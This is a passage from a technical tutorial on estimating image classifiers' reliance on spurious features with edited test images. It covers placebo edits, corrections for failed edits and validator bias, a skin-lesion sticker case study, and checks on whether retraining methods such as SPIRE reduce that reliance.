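Jung and colleagues also calculated group gaps on the edited CelebA pictures, which is equivalent to filling every group with edited images. The normally trained classifier had a gap of 15.9 points, the smallest of the six classifiers compared this way, but its gap on natural pictures was 47.1 points, the second largest. One likely reason is that an edited "man" often keeps the long blond hair of the woman in the original, which makes the hair colour easier to recognise than in natural pictures of blond men. Some of the reversal may also be chance, because some groups contain only a few dozen of the 230 edited pictures.

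## Finding and correcting errors caused by the editing

The edited gap of 28 points in the running example would equal the spurious feature's effect only if every accepted edit removed the feature and changed nothing else. Edits can leave traces, fail to remove the feature or damage the target. The validator may accept an unrepresentative set of images, and the classifier may have seen the same kind of edit in training. Some of these problems make the gap too large and others too small, so they can partly cancel out without anyone noticing.

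### Editing traces that lower accuracy

A grey box or a smudge near a racket can make the racket harder to recognise, even for a classifier that ignores people. Accuracy on the edited images then falls by more than the feature's effect, so the edited gap is too large.

In images without the target, a trace can have the opposite effect. If it makes the classifier less likely to answer "yes", it prevents some false alarms and makes the edited hallucination gap too small. The loss from editing therefore has to be estimated separately for each class.

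A placebo edit uses the same technique as the real edit but leaves the spurious feature's value unchanged, so the accuracy lost after placebo edits estimates the loss caused by editing. If the real edit removes a player and fills the region with invented background, a placebo could replace the player with a different one or remove a bench of about the same size. LANCE's reconstructed photographs are a weaker control because the editor replaced nothing in them.

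*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how much the choice of control matters. It describes a program that searches for spurious features by editing images and confirms a feature if the edit changes the classifier's score significantly more than control edits do. The original controls were mild: a brightness change of up to 10% and a slight blur.

Alavi tested these controls by running placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another, through the same procedure. These edits didn't change the feature's value, so the procedure should have confirmed none of them, but it confirmed 10 of 30. When Alavi added another control, a placebo edit of the same kind, the procedure confirmed none. In a larger calibration, it confirmed 14 of 64 placebos under the mild controls and none under the stricter one.

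The stricter control didn't hide real effects, since all 34 real edits from the first round of the search still passed. On Waterbirds, changing the type of background lowered the classifier's log-odds for the correct class by about 9, compared with about 2 for the placebos. Roughly a fifth of the apparent effect therefore came from replacing the background, not from changing its type. Alavi added the stricter control after seeing the main results, so it wasn't a planned test.

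The choice of images contributed to the false confirmations. The program removed features from the images with the highest scores, and a large disturbance tends to lower an extreme score no matter what it changes. Editing only images that the classifier gets right causes a similar problem, because their accuracy can fall but can't rise. It is better to edit a random sample of the whole group.

A placebo for grey boxes could cover an equally large part of the court that contains neither the player nor the racket. Covering all kinds of other objects and averaging the results is a weaker control, because the average would include objects the detector relies on and because a box over a tennis player probably hides more of the image than a box over a typical object.

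### Edits that leave the spurious feature in place

If a player is still visible after a failed removal, the classifier can still use the player as evidence. The image then counts as Just Main although it belongs in Both. This makes accuracy on the filled group too high and the edited gap too small.

Someone has to check, by eye or with a detector, whether the feature changed in the accepted images. The edit success rate is the share of accepted edits in which it did.

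Alavi's results suggest that failed edits can be very common with text-guided tools. The program used Stable Diffusion to redraw regions outside the main object, or a second editor to change the whole image. A visual question-answering model then accepted an edit if its answers indicated that the edit had happened and the object was unchanged. Separate detectors measured whether the background had changed from one type to the other.

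The table gives results for Waterbirds, a version of Waterbirds with added watermarks, and UrbanCars, a set of cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds. "Removal" and "addition" refer to the feature the editor was told to remove or add.

| Dataset | Edits accepted | Background changed: removal | Background changed: addition | Background changed: placebos for removal and addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
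| Waterbirds with watermarks | 68% | 14.5% | 13.9% | 1.6% and 16.7% |
| Waterbirds | 65% | 17.0% | 25.4% | 6.0% and 15.2% |
| UrbanCars | 83% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 21.3% and 23.3% |

Only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the background. These figures are lower bounds on the success rate, because some instructions asked for something else, such as adding a sailboat. In a pilot with direct instructions to swap the background, the same inpainting method succeeded 48–79% of the time. It did much worse on other features. No editor in the pilot added or removed a watermark in more than 9% of attempts.

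The validator missed most of these failures. In the Waterbirds pilot, it marked 92.5% of the edits as applied, but only 53% of the accepted images had the requested background.

If only 14% of edits succeed and editing itself causes no loss in accuracy, a 30-point effect would appear as a gap of about 4 points. A small gap after editing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a feature, unless someone has checked that the edits removed it.

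The simplest remedy is to inspect every accepted image and discard the failures, which is practical for a few hundred images. For a larger set, one can inspect a random sample and use the results to correct the gap.

### Correcting the gap for traces and failed edits

Write e for the loss from editing, q for the success rate and g for the feature's effect, which is the true gap one wants to measure. Successful edits lower accuracy by e + g, because the feature is gone and the image also contains traces. Failed edits lower it by e alone. The average over all accepted edits is:

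q × (e + g) + (1 − q) × e = e + q × g

In words:

edited gap = editing loss + success rate × feature's effect

feature's effect = (edited gap − editing loss) / success rate

In the running example, suppose placebo edits lower accuracy by 4 points, and the feature is gone in 80 of 100 accepted edits inspected. The feature's effect is then (28 − 4) / 0.8 = 30 points. Accuracy would be 94% on the failed edits and 64% on the successful ones, which gives the observed 70% as a weighted average.

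Accuracy on the filled Just Main group becomes 98 − 30 = 68%, and balanced accuracy becomes (98 + 68 + 70 + 98) / 4 = 83.5%. The two corrections work in opposite directions:

| Correction | Feature's effect | Just Main accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 points | 70% | 84% |
| Editing loss only | 24 | 74% | 85% |
| Failed edits only | 35 | 63% | 82.3% |
| Both | 30 | 68% | 83.5% |

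Making only one correction would move the estimate further from 30 than making neither.

The formula assumes that traces reduce accuracy by the same amount in placebo, failed and successful edits. This can be false even if every edit leaves the same smudge. Suppose a classifier gives a racket a score of 0.75 and predicts "yes" above 0.5. If removing the player lowers the score by 0.2 and the smudge lowers it by 0.1, neither change alone would alter the prediction, but together they would. The placebo would show no loss, and the formula would attribute the whole error to the missing player. Comparing the scores as well as the predictions helps reveal such cases.

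It also assumes that a failed edit leaves the whole feature in place. If the editor removes the player but leaves a shadow, the classifier may lose only part of its evidence, so the edit is neither a full success nor a full failure. Finally, it assumes that whether an edit succeeds is unrelated to how much the classifier relies on the feature in that image. An editor might fail mostly on large players in the foreground, which may also influence the classifier most. The successful edits would then show a smaller average effect than removing the player from every image would.

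Placebos can also change the feature by mistake. In Alavi's results, redrawing a background with a description of its current content sometimes changed its type (last column of the table). If placebos change the feature in a share r of images, they lower accuracy by e + r × g. Subtracting this from the edited gap leaves (q − r) × g, so the correct divisor is q − r. In the running example, a placebo that changed the feature in 10% of images would raise the estimated effect to 24 / 0.7, or about 34 points.

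The correction is of little use when its divisor, q − r, is small, because dividing by a small number also magnifies sampling errors. For the addition edits in UrbanCars, q − r is only 4.4 percentage points, which would make any sampling error about 23 times as large. In the watermarked set, the placebo addition edits changed the background more often than the real ones did. These cases need better edits, because no correction can recover the effect.

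### Whether the corrected and natural estimates conflict

The corrected balanced accuracy of 83.5% is 2 points above the estimate from natural images, and the corrected accuracy on Just Main is 8 points above the natural one. To judge these differences, one needs a margin of error for the corrected effect. With s for a standard error and all quantities written as proportions:

margin of the feature's effect = 1.96 × √(s² of edited gap + s² of editing loss + effect² × s² of success rate) / success rate

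The paired standard error of the edited gap is 3.3 points. Suppose the placebo edits used another 200 images from Both and changed 10 predictions from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The editing loss then has a standard error of 1.7 points. The success rate, based on 100 inspected images, has a standard error of 4 points. The feature's effect is therefore 30 ± 10 points.

This gives an accuracy of 68 ± 10% on Just Main, compared with 60 ± 14% from the 50 natural images. The difference is 8 ± 17 points, so the two estimates are compatible. The balanced accuracies differ by 2 ± 4 points, because Just Main has a weight of a quarter and both use the same natural images for the other three groups.

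Even a clear difference would not necessarily be a contradiction, because the natural recall gap also reflects other differences between the groups. If the correction is right, those other differences account for the remaining 8 of the gap's 38 points, but the margin of error is too wide to show that they have any effect.

These margins cover only sampling error, not damage that the placebos miss or faint remains of the feature that the inspectors overlook.

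### Edits that damage the target

If an edit that removes a player also erases the racket, the test counts a correct "no" as an error, and the edited gap becomes too large. If 5% of the edited images in the running example no longer showed the target and the classifier got all of them wrong, its accuracy on the rest would be 73.7%, and the edited gap would be about 24 points instead of 28.

A similar error can occur when an edit adds the spurious feature to an image from Neither. An editor told to add a tennis player may also add a racket. The classifier would then correctly answer "yes", but the test would count that answer as a false alarm, making the hallucination gap too large.

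Placebo edits reveal damage to the target object only if they are as likely to cause it as the real edit. For example, removing a bench doesn't affect a racket that a player is holding, but replacing the player might. Checking the target directly is safer than relying on placebos.

Alavi compared the pixels inside the object's outline before and after each edit. InstructPix2Pix, a text-guided editor that can change the whole image, redrew the object in 75–81% of edits. Many of these passed the validator, so the object had changed in 39–81% of accepted edits, depending on the dataset. However, a redrawn bird may still be recognisable as the right kind, and a separate judge rejected only about half of the redrawn objects.

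Preventing the editor from changing the object nearly eliminated this problem, leaving at most 0.3% of the edited images with a damaged object. One version pasted the original object back after the edit, and another allowed changes only outside the object's outline. In these experiments, edits that did nothing were therefore a much bigger problem than edits that damaged the object.

A validator that only chooses between two classes can miss severe damage, so its options should include "neither". In another of Alavi's experiments, a network learned to make edits that changed a classifier's answer but still passed a check by CLIP. Some accepted edits of cats and dogs replaced 70–99% of the image with a striped or green pattern that hardly depended on the original. CLIP only compared how well "cat" and "dog" fitted the image, and it accepted 79% of the edits that altered the animal. For birds,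 the figure was 92%. These cases are extreme because the network had learned to get past this particular validator.

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also uses CLIP to protect the target. Its method generates faces and searches for changes, for example in hair length, that alter a classifier's answer. When the classifier being tested detects eyeglasses, a penalty discourages changes that alter CLIP's prediction about the glasses, because otherwise the search could succeed by removing them. This protection can fail when CLIP's prediction is wrong.

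People, or a model that had no part in the validation, can audit a random sample of accepted images to estimate an upper limit on the share of damaged targets. If a sample of 50 images contains no damaged targets, the upper limit is 5.8% at 95% confidence. If a sample of 300 contains none, the limit is 1%.

### A validator that accepts an unrepresentative set

If the validator rejects some kinds of images more often than others, the gap can be wrong even when every accepted edit is perfect. It can be too large or too small. For example, if the validator rejects most edits of crowded scenes, and a classifier relies on people less in those scenes, the gap on the accepted images will overstate the classifier's reliance on them.

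The error is easier to predict when the validator has the same weakness as the classifier. A validator that recognises rackets partly by the people around them may classify a racket as missing when the edit removed only the player. It would then reject valid edits, mostly ones the classifier also gets wrong, and the measured gap would be too small. In Alavi's bird experiments, the CLIP validator correctly recognised only 78.5% of birds shown on the wrong type of background.

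In the running example, removing the feature changed the classifier's answer in 60 of 200 images. Suppose all 200 edits were valid, but the validator rejected 90% of those 60 and none of the others. Then 146 images would remain, and the edited gap would fall from 28 points to about 4. Inspecting the accepted images would not reveal the error, because their edits would all be valid.

The risk grows as the acceptance rate falls. Alavi's validator accepted only 13–25% of the gender edits in CelebA. If 20% of a group's images passed and showed a 28-point effect, and the effect in the rest could be from 0 to 98 points, the effect for the whole group could be from about 6 to 84 points. With a 90% acceptance rate, the range would be about 25 to 35 points.

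Evaluators can check for bias in which edits are accepted by comparing the original images of accepted and rejected edits. If the classifier's accuracy or the size of the target differs between the two sets, they can reweight the accepted images to match the whole group. They should also look for valid edits in a sample of the rejected ones and check whether the classifier's answer changes more often on these than on accepted edits. To reduce the bias, the validator can judge the target from a close crop that excludes the surroundings. It should not see the tested classifier's answers.

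### A classifier trained on the same kind of edit

A classifier trained on edited images may use the traces of editing, such as the grey boxes in the earlier example, and its edited gap is then too small. The risk is greatest with the simplest method, which adds only images from Both with the spurious feature covered. Plumb and colleagues note that every training image with a grey box then contains the target, so a classifier can learn that a box indicates the target.

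Their runway experiment had a similar weakness. The researchers covered every plane in the training pictures with a grey box, so the boxes became as strongly correlated with runways as the planes had been. The retrained classifier could have used the boxes to score well on a test that included them. But the large gain in average precision on the balanced distribution was measured on natural images, so the boxes can't explain it.

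Luo and colleagues also retrained classifiers on the images their method generated. They report that ordinary classification improved slightly and robustness to the generated images increased greatly. The gain in robustness alone doesn't show how much less the classifiers would rely on the same features in real photographs.

Subtracting the placebo loss can't correct this error. On images from Both, a classifier that answers "yes" whenever an image contains a box is right whether the box covers the player or an empty part of the court. The placebo loss is then −2 points, the same as the edited gap, so the formula gives an effect of zero.

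Placebo edits on images without the target reveal the problem, because the boxes cause many false alarms there. Testing with a different editing technique also helps, but two techniques may leave similar traces, so natural images are the safest test.

### An error bound that allows for the validator's mistakes

Alavi also derives an upper limit on a classifier's error rate on edited images. If an edit leaves the correct label unchanged, the classifier can be wrong on the edited image only if it was already wrong on the original or its prediction changed. The error rate after such edits is therefore at most the error rate on the originals plus the prediction-change rate.

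One can't measure the change rate on valid edits directly, because some accepted edits may have damaged the target. Write d for the share of accepted edits that did. The valid edits make up the remaining 1 − d, so their change rate is at most the change rate on all accepted edits divided by 1 − d. An audit gives an upper limit for d. Adding margins for sampling error gives:

error after editing ≤ (error before + margin) + (change rate + margin) / (1 − upper limit for d)

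Each margin is √(ln(1/β) / (2n)), where n is the number of images and β is the chance of error allowed for that margin. For 95% confidence with one type of edit, β is 0.05/3, because the 5% chance of error is divided equally among the two margins and the audit.

In the running example, the error rate on the originals is 2% and the change rate is 30%. With 200 images, each margin is about 10 points, which raises these rates to about 12% and 40%. If an audit of 50 edits finds no damage, the upper limit for d at this stricter level is 7.9%. The bound is then about 12 + 40/0.92, or 56%, compared with a measured error rate of 30% on the edited images.

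The bound was also loose in Alavi's experiments. For fully retrained classifiers on the watermarked bird images, it was 7.8–8.9%, while the measured error rates were 1.6–1.8%. The two margins alone came to 2.7 and 2.9 points, even with 2,897 images. The bound held in all 20 cases tested, so it can rule out a very high error rate, but it is a poor estimate of the actual error rate.

It also doesn't test whether the edits worked. An editor that returned every image unchanged would change no predictions and give a reassuringly low bound, so the edits' success rate needs a separate check.

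The proof assumes that validation is independent of content, meaning that the images with valid, accepted edits have the same mix of contents and labels as the whole set. Alavi illustrates why this matters with a validator that accepts only images the classifier already misclassifies. If the edits never change the classifier's predictions, the error rate on the edited images is 100%, while the bound stays near its ordinary error rate.

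A validator that accepts or rejects edits based on their effect on the prediction is just as harmful. In a simulation, the bound failed in 98% of runs when the validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed a prediction. The bound never failed when the validator rejected half of them, but even that can distort the measured gap. In the running example, rejecting half of the 60 images whose predictions changed would reduce the edited gap from 28 to about 16 points.

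### What to report

Readers can judge an estimate from edited images if it comes with the following details:

- The editing tool and its version, the instructions or outlines it used, and what the edit leaves behind, such as shadows.
- The number of images attempted and accepted for each move between groups, and the main reasons for rejection.
- Who or what validated the edits, and whether the validator could see the tested classifier's answers.
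- The number of accepted edits inspected, the success rate with its interval, and an upper limit on the share with a damaged target.
- The placebo edit, the accuracy it cost in each class, and how often it changed the spurious feature by mistake.
- The classifier's accuracy on the originals of accepted and rejected edits.
- Any edited images in the classifier's training data, and the tool that made them.
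- The edited gap before and after correction, with margins of error, and the prediction-change rate.
- The accuracy on natural images in every group, with the number of images, even if one group has only a handful.

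## Skin-lesion classifiers and coloured stickers, a case with an empty group

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of close-up skin images, which researchers often use to train classifiers for skin cancer. Coloured stickers appear beside the lesion in about half of the benign images and almost never beside a malignant one. A classifier can therefore learn that a sticker means a harmless lesion, and it might then miss a cancer photographed with a sticker. The archive has too few images of malignant lesions with stickers to measure how often this would happen.

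The target here is a malignant lesion and the spurious feature is the sticker. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, give the counts for the images they downloaded:

| Group | Lesion | Sticker | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | malignant | yes | 0 |
| Just Main | malignant | no | 2,506 |
| Just Spurious | benign | yes | 8,973 |
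| Neither | benign | no | 10,325 |

The correlation is negative, so a classifier that relies on stickers should have a negative recall gap and a negative hallucination gap. The hallucination gap uses only the two benign groups, which are large. The recall gap and balanced accuracy depend on the Both group, which is empty.

Other marks on skin images don't cause this problem. For example, some skin microscopes leave dark corners in pictures of malignant and benign lesions alike, so Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) could collect a test set of 2,062 melanomas and 2,062 other lesions, all with dark corners.

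### Inserting stickers and painting them out

Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. To catch more cancers, they counted a lesion as malignant if the network gave it a probability of malignancy above 0.4. On natural test images, the classifier correctly classified 90.2% of malignant lesions and 75.0% of benign ones.

The Both group is empty, so the recall gap could be anywhere from −90 to +10 points. Balanced accuracy could only range from about 73% to 79%, because only 11.5% of the images are malignant and the Both group has a weight of less than 6%.

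The researchers filled the empty group by cutting stickers out of benign images and pasting them into malignant test images. Some stickers covered part of the lesion, so the researchers checked the results by eye and kept 361 of the 492 images.

They also removed the stickers from benign test images with an inpainting network, which they had trained only on images without stickers so that it would fill the gap with skin. The sticker outlines came from an earlier study and sometimes missed the edge of a sticker. The researchers enlarged every outline before inpainting because the network might have used the leftover colour to restore the sticker.

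The table shows the share of correct answers. The researchers trained the second classifier in the same way, but first painted the stickers out of all the training images.

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no sticker | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, sticker inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign, natural sticker | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, sticker painted out | 78.8% | 99.3% |
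| Benign, no sticker | 53.7% | 58.6% |

The original classifier recognised 320 of the 361 malignant lesions without a sticker, but only 69 after a sticker was inserted. The edited gap is 69.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The prediction-change rate is also 69.5%, so all the changes went from right to wrong. The accuracies imply that this rate is a share of all 361 images, although the paper describes it as the share of initially correct diagnoses that became wrong. After the insertion, the classifier missed 251 of the 320 lesions it had first recognised, or 78%.

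Balanced accuracy hardly reflects this failure. Using 19.1% as the accuracy on Both gives a balanced accuracy of about 74%, compared with a standard accuracy of about 77%.

### Two checks on the edits

Inpainting might affect the classifier even if it doesn't remove a sticker. As a control, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random ovals in images without stickers. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 87.0% on malignant images and rose from 53.7% to 55.9% on benign ones, so inpainting made "benign" answers slightly more likely. Many of the largest changes occurred where an oval covered part of the lesion. In a few others, the oval covered ruler markings, which are more common beside malignant lesions and may be another spurious feature.

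The second check was whether the inserted stickers lowered the predicted probability by hiding something useful in the malignant images. When the researchers painted skin over the same areas instead, the large drops did not occur, so hiding those areas was not the main cause. The check doesn't show whether the classifier reacts to the sharp edges or unusual lighting of a pasted object. Pasting in an object of the same size with no link to either diagnosis would be a better placebo for that.

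### Why benign images with stickers are easier

Both benign groups are large, but the hallucination gap between them is hard to interpret. The original classifier's accuracy is 53.7% on benign images without stickers and 99.9% on those with them, a gap of −46.2 points. When the researchers painted the stickers out, accuracy fell by 21.1 points to 78.8%, leaving it 25.1 points above the accuracy on images that never had a sticker. Inpainting had a small benefit in the placebo test, and correcting for it would make the 21.1-point drop and the 25.1-point remainder about equal. Roughly half of the gap therefore seems to come from something other than the stickers.

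Nauta and colleagues suggest that stickers may be more common in images that are more clearly benign. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) report that benign images with stickers are consistently at a lower scale than the others, and may be easier to classify even for a network that ignores the stickers.

The patients also differ between images with and without stickers. According to *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* (2018), the archive then held nearly 14,000 images, and the ones with stickers were the more than 9,000 that showed benign lesions in children. The researchers cropped the stickers out before training, but a network can still use any visible difference between children's skin and adults' skin.

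Painting out the stickers lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy on benign images by only 0.6 points, but its natural hallucination gap was still −41.3 points. Someone who looked only at the natural gap would conclude that retraining had achieved little.

The 0.6-point figure may be too favourable. The retrained classifier had seen thousands of benign images with painted-out stickers and no malignant ones, so it could have learned to treat traces of inpainting as a sign of a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues considered this and found little evidence for it. But in the placebo test, random inpainting lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy on malignant images by 7.5 points and raised it on benign ones by 4.6, both about twice the shifts in the original classifier.

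### SPIRE's sticker finder and its edited test group

Plumb and colleagues also tested SPIRE on ISIC images. The images came without sticker outlines, so the researchers built a simple tool to find the stickers:

1. A segmentation program divides each image into small regions of similar colour, and the tool records each region's average colour.
2. A clustering program sorts these colours into nine clusters.
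3. A person looks at a few images from each cluster and decides whether the cluster represents stickers.
4. For a new region, the tool finds the cluster with the most similar colours and labels the region accordingly.

The tool found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99.0% of the regions it labelled as stickers were in fact stickers. Using it took far less work than outlining every sticker by hand.

If the tool that misses 13.3% of stickers also sorts images into groups, its errors can still affect the results. With the counts from Nauta and colleagues, it would put about 1,200 benign images with stickers in the Neither group, where they would make up a tenth of the images. The original classifier's measured accuracy on that group would rise from 53.7% to about 58%, and the hallucination gap would shrink from −46 to about −41 points.

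SPIRE's retraining adds stickers to every training image that has none and removes them from every image that has them. The table shows results averaged over eight training runs. Average precision is out of 100, and the gaps are the unsigned averages over all thresholds.

| Classifier | Average precision, original data | Average precision, balanced distribution | Change in recall gap | Change in hallucination gap |
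|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 78.3 | 71.0 | | |
| Retrained with SPIRE | 78.8 | 76.4 | −20.5% | −39.0% |
| Retrained with Feature Splitting | 70.7 | 68.0 | −31.3% | −61.0% |

The rise from 71.0 to 76.4 is more than twice its standard deviation between runs (2.4 points), so it is unlikely to be chance. But there were too few malignant images with stickers, so the researchers had to use edited images for the Both group. They warn that this may affect average precision on the balanced distribution and the recall gap.

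The warning matters because SPIRE also trained on edited images of this kind. In its training set, essentially all natural stickers appear beside benign lesions, while pasted stickers appear beside both benign and malignant ones. With the counts above, about one in five images with a pasted sticker would show a malignant lesion. A classifier that could distinguish pasted stickers from natural ones might learn to ignore only the pasted ones and still treat natural stickers as evidence that a lesion is benign. It would then do well on the edited test images but still miss a cancer photographed with a natural sticker.

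Plumb and colleagues argue that SPIRE is still an improvement, citing the two results that don't depend on Both. One, average precision on the original data, rose by 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 4.9, which is no clear change. The other, a smaller hallucination gap, is better evidence, but Feature Splitting reduced that gap even more while making the classifier worse overall, and some of the gap probably comes from the easier images rather than the stickers.

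### Blending stickers in gradually

A pasted sticker is either present or absent, so comparing an image with and without it shows only the total change in the classifier's output. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) made stickers appear in small steps and recorded the output at each step. They used ten melanoma images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly, with five different stickers for each.

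Their score is the average size of the output change per step, so 0.01 means one percentage point per step. They compared networks trained with stickers on half of the benign moles, networks trained without stickers, and networks with weights from ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs.

| Network | Trained with stickers on benign moles | Trained without stickers | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
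| ResNet18 | 0.00531 | 0.00061 | 0.00062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00495 | 0.00018 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00519 | 0.00001 | 0.00081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00208 | 0.00016 | 0.00129 |

In every row, the output of the network trained with stickers changed more than eight times as much as that of the network trained without them. On average, adding the sticker changed the prediction of the ResNet18 trained with stickers from melanoma to healthy. The networks trained without stickers are a useful control because their outputs hardly changed when the same objects were pasted in.

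The score measures the size of the changes, not their direction, and it isn't a misdiagnosis rate. The direction has to be read from the plotted outputs. Ten images are also too few to estimate accuracy on Both, and choosing only correctly diagnosed ones would bias the estimate.

### Inserting artefacts at controlled rates

Nobody controlled how the ISIC stickers were distributed, so the archive can't show how a classifier's reliance would change if the stickers were rarer. In *ICON decomposition* (August 2026), Rane, Simnacher and colleagues instead used a spurious feature they added themselves, the outline of a microscope lens. They made versions of a 2019 ISIC dataset with the outline in between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a VGG16 network on each.

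They then compared each network's class-balanced accuracy on test images with the lens and on the same images without it. The difference rose from 0.2 points when 10% of melanoma images had the lens to 7.0 points when 90% did.

These differences look small because they average over nine diagnoses, and only melanoma images had the lens. If each diagnosis has equal weight, one can work out the loss on the affected images by multiplying by nine and dividing by the share with the lens:

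| Melanoma images with the lens | Difference in class-balanced accuracy | Implied loss on those images without the lens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | about 18 points |
| 40% | 1.3 | about 29 |
| 90% | 7.0 | about 70 |

So even the network whose training images included the lens least often probably relied on it to some extent. The reported difference grows 35-fold and the implied loss only about fourfold. The reported difference grows more because the test sets also contain more images with the lens.

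The paper's main contribution, ICON, examines a network's internal representation of the images. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer each labelled concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. As the lens became more common in training, the lens's share of the explained variation in the final layer rose from about 0% to 43%.

The researchers also tested a network trained only on images without the lens. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, even when the lens was strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images. A linear probe, a common alternative that checks whether a concept can be predicted from the representation, assigned it up to 12%.

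ICON could help someone decide which artefacts to test, but it can't make up for an empty group, because a share of internal variation can't be used to work out how many cancers a classifier would miss. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests.

### Which conclusions survive a change of method

The best-supported conclusion is that classifiers trained on these data use a sticker as evidence that a lesion is benign. They predict "malignant" more often when stickers are painted out and "benign" more often when stickers are inserted. The two edits leave different traces in the image, so a single editing artifact is unlikely to explain both results. The finding also holds for several network designs, and whether stickers are inserted gradually or suddenly.

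The size of the effect on malignant images is less certain. Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier had seen no intact stickers in training, but inserting them still lowered its accuracy by 32.7 points. If insertion itself had the same effect on the original classifier, only about 37 points of its 69.5-point drop would come from the learned association. Its accuracy on real malignant images with stickers could then be about 52% instead of 19%.

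Penzel and Denzler's control networks suggest that pasting alone does less harm than this. One possible reason is that Nauta and colleagues retrained only the last layers of their network and left the rest as trained on ordinary photographs. In Penzel and Denzler's comparison, all four networks with ImageNet weights reacted more to stickers than their counterparts trained on skin images without stickers, though the difference was negligible for ResNet18. The retrained classifier's probabilities were also close to the threshold, so a modest change could reverse many predictions.

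SPIRE's gain on the balanced distribution is the result that depends most on the method, because natural images can't confirm it.

A clinic could settle both questions by photographing the same malignant lesions with and without a real sticker, which would fill the empty group without editing any images. Thirty pairs would be nearly enough to distinguish an accuracy of 20% from one of 52%.

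## Judging whether a change to the model reduced its reliance

Developers can try to reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature by retraining it, for example on edited pictures or with more weight on the rare groups. They can check whether this worked by computing the same metrics before and after retraining. A smaller gap alone doesn't show that it worked, because a gap shrinks just as much when the higher accuracy falls as when the lower one rises.

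### Gaps that close because the better group gets worse

The table shows the running example and two invented ways of retraining it.

| | Before | Retraining A | Retraining B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Both | 98% | 70% | 94% |
| Accuracy on Just Main | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy on Just Spurious | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on Neither | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| Recall gap | 38 points | 0 | 14 |
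| Hallucination gap | 28 points | 0 | 12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.5% | 75% | 88.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Retraining A removes both gaps, but balanced accuracy falls by 6.5 points, which means the classifier makes more mistakes than before even on a mix of pictures where the feature doesn't help. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal this, because it rises by 10 points. Retraining B leaves part of each gap but produces a much better classifier.

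To see where a smaller gap comes from, one can split the reduction in two:

reduction in recall gap = fall in accuracy on Both + rise in accuracy on Just Main

For A, this is 38 = 28 + 10, so most of the reduction comes from lost accuracy. For B, it is 24 = 4 + 20, so only 4 points do. The same split works for the hallucination gap, using Neither and Just Spurious.

Some loss of accuracy on the better group is normal. If the original detector could find a blurred racket only because of the player, a detector that ignores players will miss it. Balanced accuracy shows whether the gains elsewhere outweigh such losses.

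The old and new classifiers label the same test pictures, so the paired standard error from the section on edited images applies here. Suppose that, on the 50 Just Main pictures, the new classifier corrects 12 of the old one's errors and makes 2 new errors. The gain is 20 ± 14 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a margin of 18 points.

Plumb and colleagues saw gaps shrink while accuracy fell in their controlled experiment with pairs of COCO objects. Of the five earlier methods they compared with SPIRE, only two substantially reduced the gaps: Quantifying and Controlling the Effects of Context (QCEC) and Gradient Supervision. Both train on edited pictures, and both lowered balanced accuracy unless the target appeared in at least 90% of the training pictures that contained the second object.

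QCEC removes either the target or the second object from each picture at random, regardless of how common each combination is. Suppose the target appears in 10 of 100 training pictures with the second object and in 90 of 100 without it. After QCEC adds its edited pictures, the target appears in 10 of 105 pictures with the object and 95 of 285 without it. This weakens the correlation without removing it and lowers the target's overall frequency from 50% to 27%, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. SPIRE would instead bring each of the four combinations to 90 pictures.

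### SPIRE's results on the whole of COCO

In the full COCO experiment, Plumb and colleagues tried to reduce the detector's reliance on all 29 pairs they had identified. They retrained only the part of the final layer that produces the answer for each affected target. If a target had several spurious objects, such as people and cats for ties, they combined the edited pictures for all those objects.

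The table compares the result with Feature Splitting, the earlier method with the best average balanced accuracy in the controlled experiment. Mean average precision is averaged over object classes and balanced average precision over the 29 pairs, so the difference between them does not measure reliance. The changes in the gaps are means over the pairs, with medians in brackets.

| | Normally trained | SPIRE | Feature Splitting |
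|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision, original data | 64.1 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Balanced average precision | 46.2 | 47.3 | 44.7 |
| Change in average recall gap | | −14.2% (−14.5%) | +9.7% (−5.9%) |
| Change in average hallucination gap | | −28.1% (−27.3%) | +25.7% (−6.9%) |
| Mean average precision, UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Mean average precision, SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 | 18.6 |

With SPIRE, both gaps shrank and balanced average precision rose, as one would expect if the detector relied less on the spurious objects. The improvement was modest, though, with about 86% of the recall gap and 72% of the hallucination gap remaining on average.

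Feature Splitting lowered the median gaps but raised the mean gaps, so it must have reduced the gap slightly for most pairs and increased it a lot for a few. Anyone correcting many features at once should therefore check each pair as well as the average.

SPIRE's gain on UnRel and SpatialSense, the two datasets from outside COCO, is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the 50% rule or on edited test pictures.

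### Why the spread of differences matters

Plumb and colleagues averaged these results over eight training runs. They report the standard deviation of the difference between each retrained detector and the normally trained one it started from.

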